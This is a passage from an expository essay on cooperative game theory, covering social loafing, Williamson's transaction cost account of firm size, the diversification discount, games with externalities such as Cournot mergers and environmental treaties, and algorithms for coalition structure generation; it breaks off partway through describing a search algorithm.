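Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, used a similar method for clapping and shouting, and named the drop in effort "social loafing". They compared real groups with imaginary ones, in which participants wore blindfolds and headphones and wrongly believed that others were shouting with them. The first two rows of the table show the results, as reported in Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*, in percentages of what the same people produced alone. The other rows follow by subtraction, assuming that people try equally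 hard in real and imaginary groups.

| | Two people | Six people |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a real group | 71 | 40 |
| Output per person in an imaginary group | 82 | 74 |
| Loss from reduced effort | 18 | 26 |
| Remaining loss | 11 | 34 |

On these figures, reduced effort accounts for most of the loss in pairs but less than half of it in groups of six. A group can also become less efficient even when its members cannot slack. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport by the ant* describes experiments in which ant-like robots cleaned a surface. In larger groups, the robots got in each other's way more and each cleaned less.

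The shouting experiments support the idea that people try less hard in groups, but their percentages may not apply to mergers, because the students had no harvest to share and no reason to care how loud the group was. *Making better decisions in groups* lists conditions that encourage loafing, such as a belief that nobody can identify one's contribution or that the group can do without it. A merged business can change those conditions, for example by recording who served which customers. Simply Psychology reports research by Williams and Karau (1991) in which people even worked harder in a group than alone when the task mattered to them and they expected their partners to do badly.

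### Why one firm does not run everything

Economists have long asked a similar question about firms. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, traces it to Frank Knight in 1921 and to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why one big firm does not carry out all production. Coase argued that firms exist because using markets has costs, such as negotiating a separate contract for every exchange. If a firm saves those costs, it seems a larger firm should save more.

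Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), breaks the argument for ever larger firms into two steps. First, the acquired business carries on as before after a takeover, which he calls replication. Second, head office steps in only when it expects a net gain from coordinating the two businesses, which he calls selective intervention. The combined firm can then never do worse than its parts and will sometimes do better, so repeated mergers would end with everything in one firm.

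This is the classical argument with firms as the players, and the single firm that runs everything is the grand coalition.

Williamson rejects several answers to the puzzle, including one of his own. Knight thought that uncertainty would overwhelm the manager of a very large business. Williamson replies that merging two firms does not add to the uncertainty they face, and that the merged firm can leave each decision to whoever made it before. In the 1960s Williamson had argued that large firms need more layers of management and that information degrades as it passes through them. He compared this to an experiment in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting with an owl and ending with a cat. But this explanation assumes that everything has to go through the top, and if head office can leave a division alone, the division's information doesn't have to pass through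 those layers.

His eventual answer is that head office cannot credibly promise to leave a division alone, and the division cannot credibly promise to behave as it did when it was independent. Suppose a manufacturer buys the workshop that makes its parts, and the workshop's former owner stays on as manager. Replication and selective intervention depend on four promises:

- The manufacturer lets the manager keep the workshop's profits, after charges for overheads and equipment.
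- The manager takes proper care of equipment that now belongs to the manufacturer.
- The manufacturer gives the workshop orders only when it expects a net gain from doing so.
- The manufacturer reports those gains honestly and shares them as agreed.

Someone has to enforce these promises. For the second one, suppose that skipping maintenance saves the workshop 10 this year but leads to repairs that cost 25 later. An owner would do the maintenance, but a manager who keeps this year's profits and no longer owns the equipment gains 10 by skipping it, and the manufacturer later pays 25. The merger loses 15 unless the manufacturer prevents this, and inspections cost money that the separate firms did not have to spend.

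The manufacturer is tempted too, because it now controls the accounts and can credit the workshop with a lower price for each part or charge it more for overheads. This only moves money within the firm, so it doesn't reduce the total by itself. The total falls when the manager expects this and stops looking for savings that would go to someone else.

The firm can avoid both problems by paying the manager a salary. A salaried manager has less to gain from running down the equipment and less to lose from the way the accounts are kept, but also less reason to cut costs or improve the product. Williamson cites a 1984 newspaper report that Eastman Kodak had paid its employees $3.6 million in a year for ideas it expected would save $16 million. An independent supplier that found such savings might have kept much more of them.

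The argument is weaker when the workshop's managers were already on salaries before the takeover, because much of the loss of incentive has already happened. Williamson concedes that the puzzle then remains almost unchanged. He looks for other disadvantages of merging, such as owners watching individual divisions less closely and managers playing politics inside a larger organisation.

Williamson argues that a merger can still be worthwhile if the workshop's machines can make parts only for this manufacturer. Neither side can then easily find another partner, and they may waste a lot of time and money on disputes whenever conditions change. A merger lets one manager settle these disputes, which can outweigh the harm from weaker incentives. If the machines can serve any customer, the manufacturer can switch suppliers, so a merger brings little benefit. Williamson cites a count of more than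 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results.

Writing the four promises into the merger contract would make them binding only if a court could tell when someone had broken them. Williamson argues that poor care of equipment comes to light late and is hard to prove, and that head office can misreport what happened. So although cooperative game theory lets players make binding agreements, no enforceable contract produces the best joint plan here. A table of coalition values should therefore show what a merged firm can earn under contracts that a court could enforce, and those values may not be superadditive.

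Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, calls this one of the most difficult notions in the theory of the firm. Later work has looked for ways to limit the problem instead of treating it as all or nothing. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where managers' interventions made it hard to sustain an experiment with a very flat, decentralised organisation. It suggests that steep hierarchies, trade unions and concern for reputation can make it harder for top managers to interfere. It also reports a game-theoretic result that a head office that keeps its promise not to meddle typically has to forgo some interventions that would create value.

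### What investors pay for diversified firms

The stock market offers a rough test of whether businesses are worth more together. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, estimated what each division of a diversified American firm would be worth on its own and compared the sum with the firm's actual value. They based each estimate on the typical ratio of value to sales, or to another accounting measure, among firms that operated only in that division's industry.

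For example, suppose a firm sells $300 million of food and $100 million of machinery. If separate food firms are worth 1.5 times their sales and separate machinery firms are worth twice their sales, the two divisions together should be worth $650 million. If investors value the whole firm at $560 million, its discount is about 14%.

Berger and Ofek found an average loss in value of 13–15% for 1986–1991, with smaller losses when the divisions were in related industries. They found that firms contributed to the loss by investing too much and by using profitable divisions to subsidise weak ones. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, note that discounts measured in this way implied total losses of over $800 billion in 1995. If such losses came from combining the businesses, they would be strong evidence against superadditivity.

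But the divisions of a diversified firm may have been weak before they joined it. CFA Institute (2002) summarises research showing that companies that grew by acquisition typically bought businesses that already sold at a significant discount to others in their industry. Suppose a firm worth $300 million, typical of its industry, buys a business worth $80 million whose competitors are worth $100 million. The combined firm is worth $380 million, which is 5% below the method's benchmark of $400 million, even though the merger destroyed no value.

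In *Does diversification destroy value?*, Lamont and Polk try to get round this problem by using changes that a firm did not choose. If a firm makes both shoes and chemicals, and chemical companies everywhere start investing heavily, its two industries become less alike without any decision by the firm. They find that firms lost value when investment in their industries diverged in this way. They conclude that diversification destroys value, and consider the result consistent with firms dividing money badly between their divisions.

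*The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, a more recent paper by Hund, Monk and Tice, uses American data for 1977–2016 to challenge how researchers measure the discount. Diversified firms tend to be large and old, and Berger and Ofek's method compares them with single-industry firms that are on average 15 times smaller. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for larger firms. Firms with sales of $400 million are worth about 1.60 times their sales, and firms half that size about 1.78 times, so comparing the two produces a discount of 10.7% whether or not the larger firm is diversified.

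When Hund and colleagues applied the traditional measure to single-industry firms as large as the diversified ones, they found almost the same discount. The discount also remained when they assigned industries at random. When they compared diversified firms with others of similar sales and age, the discount became a premium. They then combined the two methods, giving more weight to the one whose comparison firms had share prices that moved more closely with the diversified firm's, and found no difference in value on average. Adjusting the traditional measure to account for which firms chose to diversify had hardly reduced the discount, so they attributed it to poor comparisons instead.

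Altieri (2023), in *Survival and value*, identifies another possible bias, which arises because diversified firms are more likely to survive hard times. Suppose half of all single-industry firms are worth 100 and half are worth 40, and diversified firms have the same mix. If three in ten single-industry firms fail, all of them weak, the average value of the survivors rises from 70 to about 83. If the diversified firms all survive, their average stays at 70, so they appear to sell at a discount.

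Some of the largest diversified firms now sell at a premium. Research Affiliates' *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) estimates that in February 2026 investors valued Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft at an average of 70% more than their separate lines of business, a total difference of $5.62 trillion. The investment firm offers several explanations, including real gains from combining the businesses, faith in their leaders and high hopes for artificial intelligence. Four of the most successful companies in the world are weak evidence about the average merger, and their share prices may also include profits from weaker competition.

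Hund and colleagues' comparison is more careful, and it removes the best-known evidence that diversified firms lose value on average. But it gives the classical argument only limited support, because superadditivity requires that no merger loses value, including mergers nobody has tried, and the data cover only businesses that someone chose to combine. If managers mostly avoid mergers they expect to lose money, firms combined at random would probably do worse than the diversified firms in these studies.

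## When a group's value depends on how outsiders are grouped

When two firms merge, they may change what their rivals earn. The fourth premise of the classical argument excludes this. Suppose that delivery firms B and C merge and win some of A's customers, so that A earns 7 a week instead of 10. The merger still raises B and C's combined earnings from 14 to 15, but the total for all three firms falls from 24 to 22.

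Economists call such an effect an externality. It is negative if a merger harms outsiders, as here, and positive if the merger helps them. In *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation In Partition Function Games*, Michalak, Dowell and colleagues expect negative externalities when companies pool their research, since the partners become stronger competitors. They expect positive ones when some countries agree to fish less or cut emissions, since other countries benefit too.

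### Partition functions

A characteristic function cannot describe firm A's position, because it gives A only one value. A partition function gives each coalition a separate value for every way of grouping the other players. In the notation v(S; P), S is the coalition and P lists the coalitions that the outsiders form. Firm A's two values are v({A}; {B}, {C}) = 10 and v({A}; {B, C}) = 7. With three players, a partition function has ten values and a characteristic function has seven, because each single player has two values instead of one. With ten players, the partition function has 562,595 values and the characteristic function has 1,023.

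*On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model of herring fishing with three players: Norway, Russia, and a bloc of Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the EU. What each player can get depends on whether the other two reach an agreement.

Ray and Vohra explain how to derive a partition function from a strategic game. In a given coalition structure, each coalition chooses a joint plan for its members. The coalitions cannot make binding agreements with each other, so they play a Nash equilibrium. Each coalition's value in that structure is its equilibrium payoff. Unlike guaranteed values, these values assume that outsiders pursue their own interests.

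### Mergers that pay but lower the total

The economist Eric Maskin proposed an extension of superadditivity to such games in 2003. Two coalitions must earn at least as much merged as apart while everyone else stays in the same groups. For all disjoint coalitions S and T, and every grouping P of the remaining players,

v(S ∪ T; P) ≥ v(S; T, P) + v(T; S, P).

On the right-hand side, S and T are still separate, so each is an outsider to the other. Without externalities, the condition is ordinary superadditivity. Hafalir (2007) showed in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* that the condition no longer guarantees that the grand coalition is optimal when there are externalities.

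Three identical players are enough to show why.

| Coalition structure | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three single players | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| A pair and a single player | 4, 0 | 4 |
| All three together | 5 | 5 |

Every merger satisfies Maskin's condition. Two single players earn a total of 4 whether or not they merge. A pair and a single player earn a total of 4 apart and 5 if they merge. Yet the players' total earnings are highest if nobody merges.

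The proof that repeated merging never loses value fails at the first merger, because it assumes that a merger doesn't change what the other coalitions are worth. Here the two merging players break even, but the third drops from 2 to 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4. The second merger recovers only 1 of the lost 2.

The same problem can arise without a tie in the first merger. In an example that Michalak and colleagues take from Hafalir, each player earns 4 when all are apart, a merged pair earns 9 and leaves the third player with 1, and all three earn 11 together. Each merger gains its members 1, but the total goes from 12 to 10 and then to 11, so players who accept every profitable merger together end up with less than they had at the start.

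The proof works if mergers never harm outsiders. The merged coalition earns at least what its parts earned, and no other coalition earns less than before, so the total cannot fall. Michalak and colleagues use this argument to prove that the grand coalition is optimal in any game that satisfies Maskin's condition and has no negative externalities. They also prove that if merging never benefits the members or the outsiders, it is optimal for every player to stay alone.

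### Why the other premises still matter

Hafalir's numbers could describe players who seize each other's goods. Suppose each player owns goods worth 4, and two players who join forces can seize 3 from the third but waste 2 in the process. The pair ends up with 9 and the third player with 1. A group of all three has no outsider to take from, so its members could keep their 12. They end up with 11 only if running the larger group uses up 1, perhaps because three people need a coordinator and two do not.

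Every example of this kind must include some such cost or restriction. Huang and Sjöström point out that if a partition function comes from a strategic game, no coalition structure earns more in total than the grand coalition, because the grand coalition can choose any combination of plans. A failure of the fourth premise can therefore make some mergers lose value, but the grand coalition remains optimal unless one of the other three premises also fails.

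In Huang and Sjöström's political example, a left-wing party may lose supporters if it governs with a right-wing party, so a government of the left, middle and right may be worth less than one of the middle and right alone.

### Conditions that restore the result

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, calls a game with externalities "grand-coalition superadditive" if the grand coalition is optimal. De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, call the same condition "superadditive" and attribute that usage to Maskin, so the word needs care here.

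Alonso-Meijide and colleagues instead strengthen the condition on mergers. They value S under any grouping of the players outside S, and T under any grouping of the players outside T, even if the two groupings could not exist at the same time. The merged coalition must earn at least the sum of those two values when the remaining players stay divided wherever either grouping divides them.

In the 2, 4, 5 example, player 1 is worth 2 when all players act alone, and players 2 and 3 are worth 4 as a pair. The stronger condition therefore requires the grand coalition to earn at least 6, but it earns only 5.

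This fixes the step that failed. In a structure S₁, S₂, S₃, …, merging S₁ with S₂ may reduce S₃'s value. When S₃ then joins them, the stronger condition lets us count S₃ at its value in the original structure. The same holds for each coalition that joins later, so v(N) is at least the original total.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues compare their condition with a weaker one that Abe proposed in 2016. Abe takes each coalition's highest value under any grouping of outsiders and requires that these values form a superadditive characteristic function. If they do, the grand coalition is optimal, because no coalition in any structure can earn more than its highest value.

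Hafalir's own condition resembles convexity and also covers coalitions that overlap. Writing S∖T for the members of S who are not in T, it requires

v(S ∪ T; P) + v(S ∩ T; S∖T, T∖S, P) ≥ v(S; T∖S, P) + v(T; S∖T, P).

For the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} in the 2, 4, 5 example, the left side is 5 + 2 and the right side is 4 + 4, so the condition fails. It would hold if the grand coalition earned 6.

These conditions can be stricter than optimality requires. In the game where pairs earn 9, the grand coalition would be optimal if it earned 12, but it would have to earn 13 to satisfy Alonso-Meijide and colleagues' condition and 14 to satisfy Hafalir's. Hafalir shows that the convexity condition makes a suitably defined core non-empty, so it also helps with dividing the proceeds.

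### Three firms that choose how much to sell

Mergers can also hurt the firms that merge and help their rivals. In a model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. For example, three identical firms might have no costs and face a price of 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold.

If the other firms sell R between them, a firm that sells q earns q(1 − R − q). This is largest at q = (1 − R)/2. When m sellers all choose this way, each sells 1/(m + 1), the price is also 1/(m + 1), and each earns 1/(m + 1)². A merged pair maximises its joint profit, so it behaves as one seller.

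| Coalition structure | Price | Profit of each coalition | Total profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| A pair and a single firm | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| One merged firm | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

When three firms are separate, two of them earn 1/8 between them. If those two merge, they earn 1/9, a loss of 1/72, while the third firm's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9. Maskin's condition therefore fails, although the grand coalition is best for the firms.

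The pair loses because the third firm responds to the merger by selling more. At first each firm sells 1/4. If the third firm kept selling 1/4, the merged pair would cut its sales from 1/2 to 3/8, the price would rise to 3/8, and the pair would earn 9/64, which is more than the 1/8 it earned before. But when the pair sells less, the third firm gains by selling more, and in the new equilibrium the pair and the third firm each sell 1/3.

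The pair could avoid the loss by committing to sell 1/2, the total its members sold before. The third firm's best response would then be to keep selling 1/4, and nobody's profit would change. Without a binding commitment, however, the pair would earn more by selling 3/8 if the third firm sold 1/4. The pair can still choose to sell 1/2, but the third firm has no reason to expect it to.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, drew attention to this consequence of Cournot's model and counted it among the model's "bizarre results". It is not confined to small markets. If k of n identical firms merge, their joint profit changes from k/(n + 1)² to 1/(n − k + 2)². Rearranging shows that the merger pays only if

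k + √k > n + 1.

A merger is profitable only if it includes more than 80% of the firms, however many there are. With ten firms, at least nine have to merge.

These figures assume that merging saves no costs. The pair in the three-firm example would earn as much as before if it saved 1/72, or a ninth of its earlier combined profit, by closing one of its head offices. A real merger can therefore raise profits without contradicting the model.

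The last column of the table shows how much more buyers would be willing to pay than they do. Adding it to total profit gives 0.469 for three separate firms, 0.444 for a pair and a single firm, and 0.375 for a monopoly. This order reverses the firms' ranking, which leaves out consumers because they are not players.

### The gain from staying out

If all three firms merge and share the monopoly profit of 1/4 equally, each gets 1/12. A firm that stays out while the other two remain merged gets 1/9. Unequal shares cannot remove the incentive to stay out, because paying every firm 1/9 would take 1/3, which is more than the monopoly earns.

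But the other two firms would earn 1/8 between them if they split, which is more than the 1/9 they earn as a merged pair. The firm that stayed out would then get 1/16, less than its 1/12 share of the monopoly profit. It therefore gains by staying out only if the other two cannot dissolve their agreement.

Some theories assume that the players left behind stay together, and others assume that they all separate. Ray and Vohra argue that a theory should instead predict what those players will do. Huang and Sjöström do this with the recursive core, in which a coalition expects outsiders to act in their own best interest. Each firm then expects the other two to split if it leaves, so it accepts its 1/12.

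The threat of a split fails when the remaining players do better together. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, describes three players who can produce a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped produce it. Working as a pair, players 1 and 2 can earn 12, players 1 and 3 can earn 13, and players 2 and 3 can earn 14. The player left out of the pair gets a benefit of 9 for free. All three together earn 24, and if nobody cooperates they earn nothing.

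The grand coalition is optimal, since the best alternative yields 14 + 9 = 23. But if one player leaves, the other two will stay together, because they would get nothing by splitting up. Any player can therefore get 9 by leaving, and the grand coalition cannot give 9 to all three.

Maskin works out what happens if the players arrive at a bargaining site in the order 1, 2, 3:

1. Player 1 offers player 2 a place in a coalition. If player 2 refuses, the two will compete for player 3.
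2. In that contest, player 1 would pay up to 13 − 9 = 4, and player 2 up to 14 − 9 = 5. Player 2 would win at a price of 4 and keep 10, so player 1 has to offer player 2 at least 10 to join.
3. Player 3 can get 9 by staying out once players 1 and 2 have joined, so player 1 has to offer player 3 at least 9.
4. Forming the grand coalition would leave player 1 with 24 − 19 = 5. Player 1 prefers to stay out and take 9 while players 2 and 3 cooperate.

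The three players earn 23 instead of 24. Maskin reaches a similar conclusion for the other five orders of arrival.

De Clippel and Serrano find the same temptation without relying on this bargaining procedure. They assume that each coalition divides its earnings by a rule that agrees with the Shapley value when there are no externalities. The three players then get 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in the grand coalition, but each would get 9 by staying out while the other two cooperate. De Clippel and Serrano also give a four-player counterexample to Maskin's claim that the grand coalition forms whenever mergers do not help outsiders, which he had proved for three players.

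### Environmental treaties

Countries that share a pollution problem face a similar temptation, and no outside authority can force them to join a treaty or keep to it. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) therefore studies treaties that countries have their own reasons to sign and respect. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The economics of international agreements* (1995) works through an example with ten identical countries.

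Each country's net benefit is 10Q − q²/8, where Q is the total cut in pollution and q is the country's own cut. Every unit cut anywhere is worth 10 to each country, so a country acting alone stops at q = 40, where the next unit would cost it more than 10. If k countries sign a treaty, they count the benefit to all k of them, so each cuts 40k.

| Signatories | Net benefit of each signatory | Net benefit of each outsider | Total |
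|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

An outsider does best to cut 40 whatever the others do, so outsiders do not undo the signatories' cuts as the rival firm did in Cournot's model. Signatories gain by acting together, and outsiders benefit too. The game therefore meets both of Michalak and colleagues' conditions, and a treaty of all ten countries is optimal.

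But such a treaty is not stable. FAO calls a treaty stable if no signatory wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, assuming the other countries neither join nor leave. Any one of the ten could leave and get 32,600 instead of 20,000. In a treaty of four, a country that left would get 6,200 instead of 5,600. With three signatories, no country gains by leaving, since it gets 4,600 either way. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation.

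For any number of signatories k, the formula for net benefits implies that a signatory is willing to stay only if

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

The limit of three does not depend on the number of countries or the size of the benefits. In *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, Eichner and Pethig report the same limit for the basic model in later work on treaties, provided the model keeps each country's emissions above zero.

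This prediction depends on what a departing country expects the others to do. It need not fear that the other nine will dissolve the treaty, since that would leave them with 3,800 each instead of 16,600. But a treaty of nine is not stable either. If others also left until only three signatories remained, the first country to leave would get at most 6,200. A country that foresaw this would stay and keep its 20,000.

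Repeated dealings also give countries a reason to cooperate. A country that cheats on the full treaty for a year gains 16,200. If the others respond by ending cooperation for good, it loses 16,200 in every later year. Cheating then benefits the country only if it values a benefit next year less than half as much as the same benefit now. But if cooperation ended, the other nine countries would each lose 16,200 a year too, so they would soon want to renegotiate.

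FAO therefore also considers treaties whose punishments the other countries would be willing to carry out. This version uses different formulas for costs and benefits. With one set of numbers, at most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. If cutting pollution costs about a third less, the limit rises to 102. But countries would then make more of the cuts without a treaty, and the gain from cooperating is less than half as large for a given number of countries. Barrett concluded from both kinds of model that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

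Countries have nevertheless made more than a thousand multilateral environmental agreements, some with far more than three members. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions in the early 1990s. FAO acknowledges that its conclusions come from rather special models. In one variant of the treaty model, anywhere from none to all of the countries can sign, depending on costs and benefits, but many sign only when cooperation would add little.

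A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence against the models. As FAO points out, almost every country might sign either a treaty that achieves full cooperation or one that only records what countries would have done anyway. To tell the two apart, researchers have to estimate how much each country would have cut without the treaty.

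## Finding the best coalition structure when superadditivity fails

Players need to search for the best coalition structure only when some mergers gain value and others lose it, or when nobody knows in advance whether the game is superadditive, subadditive or neither.

The grand coalition can still be optimal when some mergers lose value, but the players have to compare it with other structures to find out.

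### Why checking every structure takes too long

Sandholm and colleagues count coalition structures by adding one player at a time. Let Z(n, i) be the number of ways to divide n players into i coalitions. The last player either joins one of i coalitions that the others have formed, or works alone beside i − 1 of them, so

Z(n, i) = i × Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1).

Three players can form one structure with one coalition, three structures with two coalitions, and one structure with three coalitions. Four players can therefore form 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 structures with two coalitions and 3 × 1 + 3 = 6 with three. Adding the grand coalition and the structure in which every player is alone brings the total to 15.

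Ten players can form 115,975 coalition structures, 15 players 1,382,958,545 and 20 players about 5.2 × 10¹³. A computer checking a million structures a second would need 23 minutes for 15 players, 20 months for 20 players and almost 150,000 years for 25.

### What a partial search can guarantee

The same coalitions appear in many different structures, so examining some structures can put a limit on how much better the skipped ones could be. Sandholm and colleagues worked out this limit, assuming that no coalition has a negative value.

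They arrange the structures in levels by number of coalitions. The lowest level contains only the grand coalition, the next contains every division into two coalitions, and the top level contains only complete separation. For four players, the levels contain 1, 7, 6 and 1 structures. For n players, their theorem gives three results:

- A search that has seen fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures cannot guarantee any share of the optimal total.
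- The two lowest levels contain exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures, and the best of these is worth at least 1/n of the optimum.
- If the search also looks at complete separation, the guarantee rises to 2/n when n is even and 2/(n + 1) when n is odd.

Searching fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures is not enough. Player 1 can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, because each of the other n − 1 players can be in or out. Every structure contains exactly one of these coalitions, so a smaller search misses at least one of them, and that coalition could be worth a million times as much as all the others.

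The two lowest levels include every coalition, since each one except the grand coalition is paired with the coalition of all the other players. Let b be the value of the best structure in these levels. No coalition is worth more than b, because the structure in these levels that contains it would then be worth more than b too. The optimal structure has at most n coalitions, so it is worth at most nb.

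Improving this guarantee requires searching more structures. Suppose each player is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth 0. The best structure in the two lowest levels has one player alone and the rest together, and is worth 1, while the structure with every player alone is worth n.

Checking complete separation as well rules out this example. With ten players, let b now be the best total among all the structures checked so far. The players who are alone in the optimal structure are together worth at most b, because complete separation includes them all as single players. Every other coalition in the optimal structure has at least two members and is also worth at most b. The optimal structure therefore has either five pairs, or at most four coalitions of two or more and perhaps some single players, so it is worth at most 5b. Checking this one extra structure raises the guarantee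 from a tenth of the optimal value to a fifth.

No other set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures gives a guarantee. A search of that size can cover each coalition only once. Apart from the grand coalition, it must cover 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 structures, an average of exactly two per structure. Each of these structures contains at least two coalitions, so none can contain more.

After checking the structure in which every player is alone, Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm searches structures with n − 1 coalitions, then n − 2, and so on. For ten players, their formulas give the following guarantees.

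| Structures seen | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 511 | None |
| 512 | 1/10 |
| 513 | 1/5 |
| 1,308 | 1/3 |
| 30,015 | 1/2 |
| 115,975 | All |

The first guarantee requires searching 0.44% of all coalition structures for ten players, 0.0012% for 15 and 0.0000010% for 20. But the number of structures to search doubles with each extra player. For 50 players, the search would have to cover about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ structures to guarantee at least 2% of the optimal value.

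Based on the theorem, Sandholm and colleagues advise negotiators to start from the grand coalition and consider every way to split it in two, rather than start with everyone working separately and consider mergers. A search that works upwards from single players reaches the grand coalition last, so it provides no guarantee until it has examined every structure.

If the game is superadditive, the first structure the algorithm examines is optimal, but the algorithm cannot detect this. With ten players, it would examine another 511 structures and still guarantee only that the best one found is worth at least a tenth of the optimum.

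When some coalition values are negative, Sandholm and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest value from all of them, so that none is below 0. This can change which structure is best, because it adds more to structures with more coalitions. For example, two players who are worth −2 each alone and −3 together should merge, but subtracting −3 from each value gives 1, 1 and 0, which makes separation look better. Giving every player the same bonus instead raises every structure's total equally, so the best structure stays the same, but the guarantee then applies to the raised totals.

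### Building the best structure from smaller ones

These guarantees hold even if the algorithm receives only the total value of each structure. If it also receives the value of each coalition, it has all the information it needs after searching the two lowest levels, and only has to work out which coalitions to combine. Dynamic programming does this by solving the problem for small groups first and reusing the answers for larger ones.

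Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, in *Coalition Structure Generation*, trace the method to an algorithm by Yeh. Let f(S) be the best total that the members of S can reach. For a single player, f(S) = v(S). For a larger coalition,

f(S) = the larger of v(S) and the best f(S′) + f(S″),

where S′ and S″ are any two coalitions that S can split into. To see why splits into two are enough, suppose the best division of S has five parts, and sort them into a group of two parts and a group of three. Each group must be the best way to divide its own members, since otherwise a better division of those members would improve the whole.

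For example, the six players who had to keep each other informed are identical, so the method needs only one row for each group size. When each pair spends 2 on communication, groups of one to six players are worth 8, 26, 42, 56, 68 and 78.

| Group size | Value if kept whole | Best split | Total after split | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – | 8 |
| 2 | 26 | 1 + 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | 42 | 1 + 2 | 34 | 42 |
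| 4 | 56 | 2 + 2 | 52 | 56 |
| 5 | 68 | 2 + 3 | 68 | 68 |
| 6 | 78 | 3 + 3 | 84 | 84 |

Reading the table from the bottom gives the best structure. Six players should split into two groups of three, and each group should stay whole, for a total value of 84.

The last column is the game's superadditive cover, so dynamic programming also shows whether a game is superadditive. A game is superadditive if the method never finds a way to split a coalition that is worth more than the whole coalition. Here it finds such a split only in the last row, so the game would be superadditive with five players but is not with six.

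Rahwan and colleagues' example with four different players shows why the formula adds best totals rather than coalition values. The grand coalition is worth 140, {1, 2} is worth 50 and {3, 4} is worth 80, so the two pairs' values add up to only 130. But players 1 and 2 are worth 30 and 40 alone, so f({1, 2}) is 70. The best structure is therefore {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, with a total of 150.

Each comparison in this method corresponds to one superadditivity inequality, because both concern a coalition and one way to split it in two. The number of comparisons therefore grows like 3ⁿ. For 20 players it is about 1.7 billion, roughly 30,000 times smaller than the number of coalition structures. The method's main drawback is that it produces no structure until it finishes, whereas Sandholm and colleagues' search can stop at any time and return the best structure found so far.

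Dynamic programming also relies on each coalition having the same value in every structure. If a coalition's value depends on how outsiders group themselves, the analyst may learn nothing about one structure from the value of another, even if the two share coalitions. Rahwan and colleagues point out that, without further information about these externalities, the analyst must search every structure to be sure of finding the best one.

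### Faster exact methods

Most of the recent progress has come from skipping comparisons. With four players, a program can ignore all the ways of splitting groups of three, which saves 12 of the 25 comparisons. It can still find {1}, {2}, {3, 4} by splitting the grand coalition into {1, 2} and {3, 4} and then splitting {1, 2}. Rahwan and colleagues describe a version of dynamic programming that avoids about two-thirds of the original steps this way.

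A program can also discard many structures at once. In the six-player game, a coalition of four and two single players earn 56 + 8 + 8 = 72. Once the program has found a structure worth 84, it can ignore all 15 structures with those coalition sizes. If the players differ, the program takes the highest value of any coalition of the right size for each coalition in the structure, and adds these values up. If the total doesn't exceed the value of the best structure found so far, it discards every structure with those sizes.

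*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) combines both ideas. For each number of players, the program works out in advance which coalition sizes it has to split. With ten players, one process splits coalitions of 2, 4, 6 and 10 members while another splits those of 2, 8 and 10, and together they cover every structure.

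The dynamic programming part took 1.7 seconds for 20 players and 3,390 seconds for 27, compared with 3.7 and 7,078 seconds for an older method. These times depend only on the number of players, but the full algorithm can finish sooner if it can discard many structures. If time keeps growing like 3ⁿ, the dynamic programming part would take about a day for 30 players and 170 years for 40.

In 2026, Taguelmimt and colleagues presented a method that divides the coalition structures among as many processes as it calculates to be useful. A preparatory program chooses the coalition sizes that each process should split. The method outperformed earlier exact algorithms on several, but not all, of the value distributions tested.

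An algorithm with a better theoretical limit can be much slower in practice. Rahwan and colleagues describe one whose number of steps grows only like 2ⁿ, because it packs information into numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. Multiplying those numbers takes so long that the algorithm needs several months for 15 players, while the faster version of dynamic programming takes 0.01 seconds.

### Searching without a guarantee

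For hundreds of players, a program has to settle for a good structure that may not be the best. One simple method is to start with single players and repeatedly make the merger that adds the most value. In the six-player game, this first produces three pairs, worth 78 in total, and then merges two of the pairs, which raises the total to 82. The only merger left would form the grand coalition, worth 78, so the program stops at 82, which is 2 below the optimum.

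Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, avoid such dead ends by letting their program split coalitions as well as merge them. In its basic form, the program works as follows:

1. It takes a structure and lists every structure it can reach with one merger or one split.
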